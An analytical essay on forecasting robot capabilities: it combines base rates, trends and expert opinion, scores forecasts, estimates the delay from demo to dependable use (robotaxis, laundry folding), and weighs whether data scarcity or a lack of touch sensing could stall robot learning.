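Half a dozen well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when people remember them because the forecasts were so wrong. It is better to adjust an expert's date according to what the forecast's wording requires of the robot. It makes sense to move the date somewhat earlier if one slow success is enough, but it should move later if the robot has to be fast, reliable or able to handle anything.

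### Combining a base rate, a trend and expert opinion

One example is the earlier question of whether a video will show a robot folding a basket of 20 items, including a fitted sheet, by the end of 2028. One success is enough for a yes, even if the robot is slow. The deadline is almost 25 months from 5 December 2026.

Across Holson's two lists combined, robots solved about 4.9% of the open tasks per month. At this base rate, an open task has about a 70% chance of being solved within 25 months.

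To apply the trend, suppose that today's best robot would finish 1% of such baskets. This guess is deliberately low, to allow for the sheet and the tangled heap. On Playground's slower trend, the odds of success double about every five months, so they would grow about thirtyfold by the deadline, to roughly one success in four attempts. A team that filmed ten attempts would then have about a 94% chance of at least one success. The trend might slow, or nobody might film a basket, so a forecast of 80% seems fair.

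Expert opinion is less encouraging. The 2022 survey gave a 50% chance that robots would fold laundry at shop speed by 2027. That is harder in one respect than the basket question, which allows far more time. But the forecast date has already been pushed back once, and the survey didn't mention fitted sheets. I estimate the probability for the basket question at about 60%.

A simple way to combine the three is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean. The odds are 2.33, 4 and 1.5 to one:

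$$(2.33\times 4\times 1.5)^{1/3}\approx 2.4,\qquad \frac{2.4}{1+2.4}\approx 0.71$$

The combined forecast is 71%. Halving the weight on the trend would give 69%, so the exact weights matter little when the inputs are this close. If one input had been 10%, the forecaster would need to find out why before averaging.

The experts have seen the same videos and know about the same trend, so their three forecasts aren't independent evidence. Multiplying the odds without taking the cube root would treat them as independent, each starting from even odds, and would give 14 to one, or 93%.

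### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that a robot folds the basket in time, but that Holson's bed and yo-yo tasks are both still unsolved at the end of 2027. The first row uses the forecasts reached so far for these tasks:

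| Forecaster | Basket | Bed | Yo-yo | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined evidence | 71% | 50% | 21% | 0.13 |
| Enthusiast | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.60 |
| Sceptic | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.30 |

The enthusiast scores so poorly because squaring the errors gives confident mistakes a lot of weight. The ranking could change with other outcomes, and three questions are far too few to show who forecasts better.

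The 2016 survey shows how unstable such a score can be. A researcher at Rethink Priorities scored its median forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). They got 0.21 across all 32 tasks, a little better than answering 50% to everything, and would have scored worse if every date had been 1.5 times nearer or further away. The researcher judged that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics.

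Applying the same method to the three robot tasks alone gives a score of 0.09. The survey implied a 50% chance that the laundry task would be done by early 2023 and a 10% chance for each of the other two, and none had been done by then. The score is excellent, but a forecast of 0% for all three would have scored a perfect zero.

By mid-2026 the same survey answers implied a 90% probability for laundry and 50% for LEGO and the race. If laundry still counts as not feasible, the average score on the three tasks is now 0.44, far worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% on each. If a judge decides that a top lab could match a shop worker at laundry within a year, the average is 0.17. The verdicts on LEGO and the race don't affect the average, since a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

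For every question, a forecaster can record the base rate, the trend figure, the expert figure and the combined forecast, and score each separately. After several dozen questions, the scores may show which input deserves more weight. The questions should cover many tasks and companies, so that most of the outcomes don't depend on one company's next robot.

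## How long it takes to get from a demo to dependable use

A forecast of when a robot will first succeed at a task doesn't cover how long people will then wait for one they can rely on. That wait was between 11 and 15 years for driverless taxis, depending on how it is measured, and may have been as little as three years for folding towels in a commercial laundry.

### What goes wrong after the demo

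Most demos last minutes, and many faults take longer to appear. Dyna Robotics, a start-up that makes robots for folding tasks, found that its earlier models became unstable after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Hardware faults can take longer still. Understanding AI describes humanoids from Agility Robotics that worked for some time before they began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps, crouching was enough to disconnect a cable, which reconnected when the robot stood up.

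Heat is a more ordinary problem. Operators of Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, get 5 to 15 minutes of work from it before it has to cool down for about 10 minutes, so it works about 33% to 60% of the time.

New objects cause delays too. A Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse took around 40 seconds to move each box and needed about five minutes of training for every new product. Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast. A warehouse can accommodate that training, but few householders would want to train a robot on each new mug.

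A robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 home robot would pay for itself in around two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit. If the full cost is more than $40,000, it would take over four years. A home robot may need less installation work than a factory robot, but somebody still has to repair it. Brooks says in *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots* that once customers rely on about 100 robots, the maker needs a support team on call day and night.

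### Epoch AI's five stages

In their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain sorted 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially:

| Stage | Meaning | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have the individual skills, with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
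| Validated in lab | Robots do most of it fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sort packages; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Transport a person inside a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items; maneuver underwater |

Warehouse picking is rated near the top because Amazon and others already use robots for it commercially. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads cardboard boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. The rating is still slightly generous, because Vulcan, which handles the fragile items the task requires, was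 officially in beta a year earlier, and Stretch, which is fully on sale, handles only boxes.

For furniture assembly, the best evidence was a Berkeley robot that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. Epoch's task requires a robot to build something like a dressing table, from a design it hasn't trained on, in at most four times as long as a person takes.

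Dexterity explains only part of the gap. Amazon can keep people out of Vulcan's work area and arrange the shelves to suit it, and a missed pick wastes a few seconds. A furniture robot has to get a long series of different steps right, and one panel fitted backwards can spoil the table.

The labels depend heavily on how Epoch defined each task. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability, at human speed, for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. Cable insertion is still only at the second stage because Epoch's version takes place inside a cramped PC case.

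Rivière and Denain's laundry rating is now out of date. They kept it lower because nobody had commercially deployed a robot for the full range of basic clothing. In early 2026, Weave Robotics began shipping a folding robot called Isaac to homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for $7,999, according to Popular Science. *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (Electronics360, 2026) reports that Isaac takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load. These home deliveries fit "pilot deployment", but they are weak evidence of dependability.

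Tidying may also have moved closer to dependable use. X Square Robot told Global Times that it had received several hundred bookings for a home-cleaning service it launched in March (*From hotels to homes, China's service robots move beyond showrooms*, 2026). Each robot works alongside a human cleaner, so the bookings don't show how much the robot could do alone.

### Google's cars from 2009 to 2026

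Self-driving cars have the best-documented delay of any robot. The dates up to 2024 come from the company history published by Waymo, as Google's project is now called:

| Year | Milestone | Years since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google sets out to drive ten 100-mile routes without interruption, and succeeds within months | 0 |
| 2015 | Steve Mahan, who is blind, rides through Austin in a car with no steering wheel or pedals | 6 |
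| 2018 | Waymo starts a commercial service around Phoenix | 9 |
| 2020 | Waymo opens its fully driverless Phoenix service to the public | 11 |
| 2024 | Anyone can ride in San Francisco and Los Angeles | 15 |
| 2026 | Waymo gives 500,000 paid rides a week | 17 |

Holson's 15-year figure is therefore correct for San Francisco, but Phoenix residents waited 11 years for a driverless ride. The wait in Phoenix was five years if counted from Mahan's ride, the first with nobody to take over.

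Waymo's robotaxi service grew quickly once it worked. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*) and ten times that in March 2026, so the number doubled roughly every six and a half months. This growth was also expensive, and Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 to pay for more (Waymo, 2026). By November it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

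Growth since March is harder to measure. FutureSearch notes that Waymo still reported "over half a million" rides a week in mid-November, although its weekly driverless miles had risen by about 50% since the second quarter. If rides had risen as much as miles, the total would be about 750,000. It is probably lower, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Even 750,000 would be well short of the million a week that Waymo (2025) expected to reach by the end of 2026.

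Freeways have been a particular problem. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. That November, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone. The state barred Waymo from freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. Waymo had already made corrections for the earlier incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Construction zones are fairly common, yet they were still causing failures seventeen years after the project began.

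### Folding cloth for money

Cloth folding moved from the laboratory to paid work faster. In 2022 an international group of researchers built a two-armed system called SpeedFolding, which folded crumpled garments about seven times as fast as earlier robots, according to Michigan Public (2022). Dyna, Physical Intelligence and the French start-up Gobano have since reported these results:

| Date | System | Test | Success | Speed |
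|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | SpeedFolding | Crumpled garments in a laboratory | 93% | 30–40 an hour |
| April 2025 | Dyna's DYNA-1 | Napkins for 24 hours, in a company test | 99.4% | 60% of human output |
| By February 2026 | Dyna | More than 200,000 towels in three months, at a commercial laundry | 99% accepted | – |
| By February 2026 | Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts; harder items such as jeans | 95%; 75% | A tenth of human speed or less on jeans |
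| 2026 | Gobano | Towels for 18 hours, at an industrial laundry | 99.5% | 68% of human output |

Folding robots now keep going for longer, but they are hardly any faster. Rivière and Denain put a later Dyna model at about 40 shirts an hour, close to what SpeedFolding managed in 2022. At 68% of human output, Gobano's robot does about 12 hours of one person's work in an 18-hour shift, so it can be worth having even though a person folds faster. At Dyna's laundry, a 1% rejection rate means someone has to refold about 22 towels a day.

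The comparison with human output is somewhat doubtful. DYNA-1 folded between 700 and 850 napkins in its 24-hour run, depending on the account. If that was 60% of human output, the person needed at least a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

Folding is also only part of the job. In September 2026 Dyna introduced Taku, a wheeled robot that also loads and empties the machines. Its makers acknowledge that a robot that needs constant loading and rescuing just creates a new job of robot babysitter, according to World Journal's *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人 會洗衣、烘乾、折毛巾*. One laundry cycle takes Taku 79 steps and 13 decisions. If failures are independent, it would have to complete each step about 99.87% of the time to finish 90% of cycles without a rescue. So far Dyna claims Taku can do this work for up to an hour without help, compared with 24 hours for folding napkins alone.

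### Brooks's ten-year rule

The best-known estimate of the delay comes from *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*. Brooks thinks a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demo before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. He expects each further decade to add another nine of reliability, so 99.99% would take about twenty years.

Brooks bases this on almost five decades of building robots, and some cases fit well. Waymo took 11 years to open a driverless service. Amazon held its first picking contest in 2015 and had its Vulcan robot at work roughly ten years later. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives a slower example, a 1985 paper on how a moving robot can map its surroundings. The method took thirty years to start becoming practical.

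Towel folding took less time than the rule predicts if we count from SpeedFolding in 2022, since Dyna's robots were working in hotels and laundries by early 2026. But Pieter Abbeel's team at Berkeley began working on laundry around 2008, and slower folding robots existed before SpeedFolding. Counting from earlier work could make the delay longer than ten years. Being able to choose the starting point makes the rule hard to refute, because almost any product follows both old and recent demos.

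Newer robot models are reaching customers within months. *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026) announced a commercial robot in June that runs on π0.7, a Physical Intelligence model from the same year. The vendor promises that the robot can be working autonomously as little as eight to twelve weeks after a first site visit. This promise covers packing, picking and folding, where mistakes have minor consequences.

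None of these cases clearly beats the 99.9% part of the rule. Gobano's failure rate is five times too high, and Dyna's rejection rate in the laundry is ten times too high. The cases suggest that paid use can now begin two to four years after a good demo if customers tolerate some failures. Ten years is still a reasonable default for uses that need 99.9% reliability.

### Why each extra nine costs more

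Common failures appear early in testing, and engineers fix them first. The rest are individually rare, and there can be a great many of them. Suppose that the $k$-th most common cause of failure spoils a fraction $c/k^2$ of runs. After engineers fix the first $n$ causes, the remaining failure rate is about

$$\sum_{k>n}\frac{c}{k^2}\approx\frac{c}{n}$$

Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore means fixing ten times as many causes. The rarest of these is a hundred times rarer than before, so it takes about a hundred times as many runs to see it once. With $c=0.06$, the robot starts out failing about 10% of the time:

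| Target failure rate | Causes to fix | Runs to see the rarest one once, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 600 | 6 million |

Dyna's laundry folded about 2,200 towels a day. At that pace, 60,000 runs take about a month and 6 million take more than seven years. These run counts are invented, and a different pattern of failures would change them, but they show why reliability can improve quickly at first and then seem to stop. The long wait is also why companies want robots in the field early, since ten times as many robots would find the same faults in a tenth of the time. A better pretrained model might also remove hundreds of causes of failure at once.

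How many nines a job needs depends on what a failure costs. If a finished task is worth $v$, an attempt costs $c_r$ and a failure does damage $L$, the robot is worth using as long as its failure rate is below

$$f_{\max}=\frac{v-c_r}{v+L}$$

Suppose a folded towel is worth 20 cents, each attempt costs 10 cents, and a bad fold wastes 20 cents of someone's time. The robot breaks even if it fails a quarter of the time. If washing up is worth $5, each attempt costs $2, and a failure breaks $30 of glasses, the break-even failure rate is about 9%. If a failure while washing up instead causes an injury costing $1 million, the break-even rate is about one in 330,000.

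Slowness costs most when the work can't wait, as with an egg in a hot pan.

### Homes compared with roads

A household robot should need fewer nines of reliability than a self-driving car. Most of its mistakes are unlikely to kill anyone, and a wheeled robot can usually stop where it is when it meets a situation it can't handle, which a car on a freeway can't do safely. Its maker can start with harmless chores and keep the robot away from the stove. People have also bought robots that do one narrow job at home before. Brooks's former company, iRobot, sold tens of millions of cleaning robots.

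But manipulation is harder than driving in other ways. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Waymo also started with a finished car and only had to automate the driving, while makers of home robots are still working on the hands. And Waymo could choose a few cities and learn them thoroughly, whereas a home robot has to handle a different layout and different belongings in every house. Brooks complains that the "homes" in humanoid demos are more like film sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people in the way.

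Any robot heavy enough to be useful is a safety risk to small children. 1X plans to put humanoids in homes and has made its robot light and soft to limit injuries, but it is excluding families with young children from its testing programme.

Remote operators could bring a robot to market sooner without making it autonomous any sooner. Waymo can spread the cost of its remote staff across many paying passengers each day, but a household robot serves one family, so an hour of remote help would have to be very cheap. The first useful home robots will probably take less time than driverless taxis did, but a robot that does most of the housework unaided could easily take longer.

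### Turning a forecast of first success into a forecast of use

The forecaster first has to define "use" precisely, including the reliability and how much human help is allowed. The next step is to estimate the chance of each possible delay from comparable cases, then combine it with the forecast of first success:

$$P(\text{use by }T)=q\sum_i P(\text{first success in period }i)\;P(\text{delay}\le T-t_i)$$

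Here $t_i$ is the end of period $i$, and $q$ is the chance that anyone turns the demo into a product at all.

Take the question of whether, by the end of 2035, an ordinary household will be able to buy or hire a robot that makes beds unaided 99% of the time. The earlier forecast gave a 50% chance of a first success by the end of 2027. Towel folding took about three years to reach paid use, while warehouse picking and driverless taxis took ten or eleven. A badly made bed does no harm, but homes vary a lot, so a median delay of eight years seems fair:

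| First success | Chance | Years left | Chance the delay is short enough | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2027 | 50% | 8 | 50% | 25% |
| 2028–29 | 25% | 6 | 35% | 9% |
| 2030–31 | 10% | 4 | 20% | 2% |
| Total | | | | 36% |

With $q$ at 80%, the forecast is about 29%. Adding the median delay to the median date of first success would give the end of 2035, and so a forecast of 50%. That shortcut ignores demos that never become products and handles late successes badly.

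This forecast depends more on the delay than on the date of the first success. Raising the chance of a first success by 2027 from 50% to 80%, and lowering the chances for the later periods to 10% and 5%, raises the forecast only to 36%. With the original chances of a first success, the forecast is 50% if the delay for beds is like the one for towels, with an 80% chance that eight years is enough, 70% for six and 50% for four. If the delay is like the one for cars, with chances of 25%, 10% and 5%, the forecast is 12%.

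After the first video appears, the forecaster should look for evidence of how long dependable use will take. The most useful figures are how many hours the robot runs without needing human help in homes its maker didn't choose, and how many robots one remote operator can supervise. Customer renewals after the first year would be better evidence than either.

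## Whether a shortage of data or a lack of touch will stall robot learning

The forecasts so far assume that robots will keep improving. If robot learning stopped getting better in 2027, the forecast of a 29% chance of dependable bed-making robots by the end of 2035 would be much too high. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots have far too little data to learn from. Rodney Brooks argues that the data don't include touch. Motors and hands could also limit what robots can do, however much the robots learn.

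### What would count as a stall

Robot learning has stalled when more data and computing no longer help robots learn new tasks, transfer skills to new places or work more reliably. A forecaster could call it a stall if a tenfold increase in training data and computing cuts the failure rate by less than a fifth, so that a model that failed 40% of the time still fails more than 32% of the time. At least two developers should get this result on tests they fixed in advance. New tasks, familiar tasks in new places and long runs of one task each need their own test, because progress could stop in one and continue in the others.

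The threshold of a fifth is a judgment call, but smaller gains are hard to measure. Even a fall of a fifth, from 40% to 32%, takes about 560 runs of each model to detect with 80% probability. Epoch AI's trend for the leading manipulation models up to mid-2025 shows training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. If that continues, the tenfold increase takes around a year and a half, so six months without a new record is much too short to show a stall.

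A plateau can also result from using too small a model. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, models with a billion parameters stopped improving as they trained on more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Anyone who had tried only the small model would have reported a stall, so the definition should count a plateau only if a larger model reaches it too.

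### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, compares the data used to train language models with the data available to train robots. Citing a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time. The largest robot data set that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

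He doubts that other sources can fill the gap soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Simulation works well for running and backflips, which may help explain why the Beijing sprinters improved so quickly. It works badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

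The gap has already shrunk. Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, or about 31 years, and Generalist reported more than half a million hours, or 57 years, in April 2026. Strictly speaking, this isn't robot data, because people recorded it with wearable devices while they worked. How long the rest would take depends almost entirely on whether collection grows:

| Assumption | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
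|---|---|
| One year of data per year, as in Goldberg's example | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 hours a week, Generalist's rate in November 2025 | About 1,700 years |
| Doubling every 5.6 months, as Generalist's total did up to April 2026 | About five years |

The last row extends a five-month trend for five years, so it is more of a lower limit than a forecast. Collecting a hundred thousand years of data would take about 877 million hours, a year's work for some 440,000 people. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion, roughly what Waymo raised in February 2026. According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, the company spends three dollars checking data for every dollar it spends collecting it, which would bring the total cost to $70 billion.

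Nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of data. The figure is good evidence that robot data sets are small, but hardly any evidence of how large they need to be. Hours are a poor unit for the comparison, because a person reads about 15,000 words in an hour while a teleoperated robot logs 180,000 commands, most of them nearly identical to the one before. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that robots should need even more data than language models because their problem is harder. But most robot models have already learned from the web, so they have less to learn from robot recordings.

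Goldberg expects robots that learn from data to succeed eventually, so he isn't predicting a stall in the sense defined here, but he thinks it will take a long time. He told The Robot Report that humanoid surgeons and butlers won't arrive within ten years. In the meantime, he would like companies to sell robots that combine learning with conventional engineering, and to record data while the robots work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in a decade, but if they all sorted packages, the data would be of little use for a different task, such as making a sandwich.

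### What the scaling results measure

If data are the bottleneck, the next thing to know is how much each extra hour buys. Generalist describes its results with a power law:

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and $L$ is the error when the model predicts a person's next movements in recordings it wasn't trained on. The constants $D_c$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve to each set of tasks. Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned each one on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. Different people collected the pretraining and fine-tuning recordings in different places, so the improvement can't come from overlap between them. Because the models saw examples of the tasks during fine-tuning, the curve measures how much broad experience helps a robot learn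 a task, and is weak evidence about tasks it has never been shown.

Under this law, ten times as much data multiplies the error by $10^{-\alpha}$. The exponent makes a huge difference to what that is worth:

| α | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.2 | 63% | 32 times as much |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times as much |
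| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times as much |

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* also found power laws in imitation learning, but the constants in those laws depended heavily on the set-up, including how the researchers divided the data into units for the network. An exponent measured on one company's model is therefore a weak guide to the exponent for another's.

Holson remarked that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, which is the same kind of curve. Steady progress then requires exponential growth in data. If Generalist's collection kept doubling at the pace it had up to April 2026, a tenfold increase would take about 19 months. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, going from half a million hours to five million would take almost nine years. If nobody paid for the next tenfold increase, robot learning could become very slow without meeting the definition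 of a stall.

A falling prediction error doesn't guarantee a more capable robot, because most of a recording shows the arm moving through empty air, while most failures happen around contact. *FACTR 2* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Waseda universities, describes a model whose error on a belt-fitting task was higher just before and during contact than in free motion. When training drew more often on the last second before contact, average progress over five tasks was 82%, compared with 67% when it drew more often on the contact itself. Both versions used the same 250 recordings per task, so some of the apparent shortage of data comes from training too little on the right moments.

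Generalist's own comparison of eight pretraining mixtures also suggests that prediction error alone can mislead a forecaster. On its group of real-world applications, the mixture with the worst prediction error scored best on a second measure, which checks whether a model's movements stay close to ones a person would make.

Success rates on real robots are better evidence, and they have risen a lot. Generalist fine-tuned three models on about an hour of robot data for each task:

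| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% between the two pretrained models, although the data did not quite double. No plausible power law gives a fall that steep. Most of the gain probably came from GEN-1's other changes, which included more computing, better training methods and learning from the robot's own experience. That is encouraging for anyone worried about data, because it means better methods can replace some of it. Generalist admits that GEN-1 didn't reach 99% on every task, and it describes the tasks where it did as simple.

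### Learning from video of people

People handle objects all day, so recordings of them would be the cheapest way to make up for a shortage of robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested whether robots could learn from such recordings. Workers wore cameras on their heads and wrists while they repeated household tasks, and software tracked their hands in three dimensions. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human and robot recordings. Only the human recordings showed what the robot would be tested on, such as a new kitchen or sorting eggs by colour.

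With three to five hours of these human recordings per task, success at tidying a spice rack in an unseen home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The share of eggs sorted correctly rose from 57% to 78%. The researchers compared human recordings with recordings from the robot itself on three tasks. The human recordings were nearly as useful on two of them, but much less useful on the third, clearing a table.

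The human recordings helped only models that had already trained on a wide variety of robot data. With no robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of the full variety, they added nothing. This suggests that robot data have to come first, but Generalist's models are a counterexample, since their pretraining includes no robot data. Equipment may explain the difference. At least some of Generalist's workers use handheld grippers, so their recordings show exactly when the gripper opens and closes. Kareer and colleagues found it hard to tell from video how far a hand had closed, so they had the robot learn gripping from robot data.

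None of this unlocks YouTube. The workers repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view, which people in cooking videos rarely do.

### One example instead of hundreds

A robot that could learn a task from one example would need far less data for each new task. Generalist and Skild AI both reported learning from one example in August 2026. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model gets a recording of 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input, much as a chatbot gets an example in a prompt, and then attempts the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or twisting the lid off a jar. Ten small training updates on five minutes of recordings raised the success rate to 83%.

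Generalist didn't prepare the pretraining data with these tasks in mind, but it didn't check whether the data included them, so some of the 59% could reflect tasks the model had already seen. Skild makes the same criticism of earlier work and tested its S1 model on tasks missing from the training data, including potting a plant and making pancakes. In the plant test, the robot started work 11 minutes after a person began recording the demonstration.

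Skild also ran the most useful comparison for judging a stall, training two versions of a model with the same data and computing. One takes written instructions and the other takes a video of the task. After 100,000 hours of data, the written version succeeded on 9% of steps in unseen tasks and the video version on 66%. Someone who tested only written instructions would have seen scores rise very slowly with data and might have concluded that more data would help little, when the problem was mostly how the model was told what to do.

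The 66% is less impressive than it sounds, because Skild scored each step separately and had people correct the robot's failures. If steps fail independently, a robot that gets 66% of them right finishes a ten-step task without help less than 2% of the time. Skild's videos show S1 completing whole tasks, so it can recover from some mistakes, but the company gives no success rate for unaided runs. One video worked about as well as 380 recorded examples, and 2,000 examples reached 86%. For now, reliability still requires large sets of recordings, though a single example is an easy way to get a first success.

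### How much room is left in computing

Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models were trained with about 1% of the computing used for the largest AI models in other fields. At 4.5-fold growth a year, they would need about three years to close that hundredfold gap. A hundredfold increase in computing would cut error by 60% if error followed a power law in computing with an exponent of 0.2, and by 37% if the exponent were 0.1.

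The true gap was probably wider in one sense, because Epoch's count for a robot model includes all the computing that went into the language or image model it starts from. The largest training run specific to robots used about $10^{23}$ operations, a five-thousandth of the $5\times10^{26}$ used for Grok 4, the largest model in Epoch's data. The figures leave out models such as Gemini Robotics, whose computing Epoch couldn't estimate. They also stop in mid-2025, before GEN-0, so the 1% may well be out of date.

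A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to stall robot learning in the next few years, but the spare capacity is useful only if developers have enough training data. Epoch blames the gap largely on scarce data. Its view is based on correspondence with robotics experts and their public comments, so it shouldn't count as independent support for Goldberg, though the experts could be right. The three-year estimate also assumes that people keep recording data.

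### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks's objection is more serious than Goldberg's, because if he is right, more of the same data won't help. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that the three great successes credited to learning from raw data (speech recognition, image labelling and language models) relied on more than raw data. Speech recognisers use sound already processed by methods that telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. Image networks have a structure that lets them recognise a cat in any part of the picture, and language models receive text already divided into meaningful pieces. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch, and there is no established way to record it or play it back. Brooks therefore concludes that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which said in 2025 that they would train humanoids on video of people's hands, are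 collecting the wrong data. He expected profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

He supports this with research on human hands, which have about 17,000 pressure receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled, dropped matches, and took four times as long.

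The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participant did light the match. She had learned the skill with full feeling and could still sense force in the rest of her hand, so a robot is worse off. But the result suggests that losing fingertip touch may slow a task more than it prevents it. Physical Intelligence's camera-only robots also succeeded, but slowly.

Brooks chose two of Holson's chores as examples of tasks that would be hard for robots. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robot had done one of them, cleaning peanut butter off its gripper. The other, hanging a dress shirt, is still unsolved, but the known obstacle is the gripper's width. These results count against the idea that household dexterity in general needs touch. They don't directly test his claim about humanoids trained on video, because the company used teleoperated recordings and a non-humanoid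 robot.

Several tasks on Holson's second list seem to fit Brooks's argument better. To turn to page 67 of a paperback, a robot has to separate sheets whose edges are barely distinguishable on camera, and to open a granola bar, it has to grip slippery film firmly. These tasks don't yet count as evidence for him, because nobody is known to have tried them and failed.

### Experiments that add touch

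The most careful test so far comes from Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They trained a robot arm with and without a wrist camera, and with and without two cheap touch pads on its gripper, using the same recordings each time. Two other cameras stayed on throughout. Each figure in the table comes from 60 trials:

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
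|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Holson attributed the camera-only successes to the wrist camera showing force indirectly. The results fit this fairly well. A wrist camera raised success by 18 to 28 points, and touch added less when the robot already had the camera, as one would expect if the two provide some of the same information. But touch still added 17 to 22 points with the camera, so the camera doesn't capture everything that touch does. Touch made no difference when the robot only had to put a rigid block in a box.

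The study used one robot and a small network without robot pretraining, which learned each task from about 200 recordings. A large pretrained model might extract more information from its camera images. The plug result also shows that touch alone doesn't solve the problem, since the robot still failed half the time with every sensor switched on.

Other experiments also suggest that touch helps. *τ* (2026) describes a model that completed 71% of its contact-heavy tasks, but only 29% when the researchers removed the part that handles touch. It still grasped the objects every time but failed more often at the precise work that followed. Goldberg had told The Robot Report in September 2025 that no robot could change a light bulb. A year later, a robot in *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) screwed one in with 80% success, after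 training that included touch recordings from people. Over five tasks it averaged 70%, compared with 26% for a version that had only cameras. Each task had ten trials, so the figures are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck.

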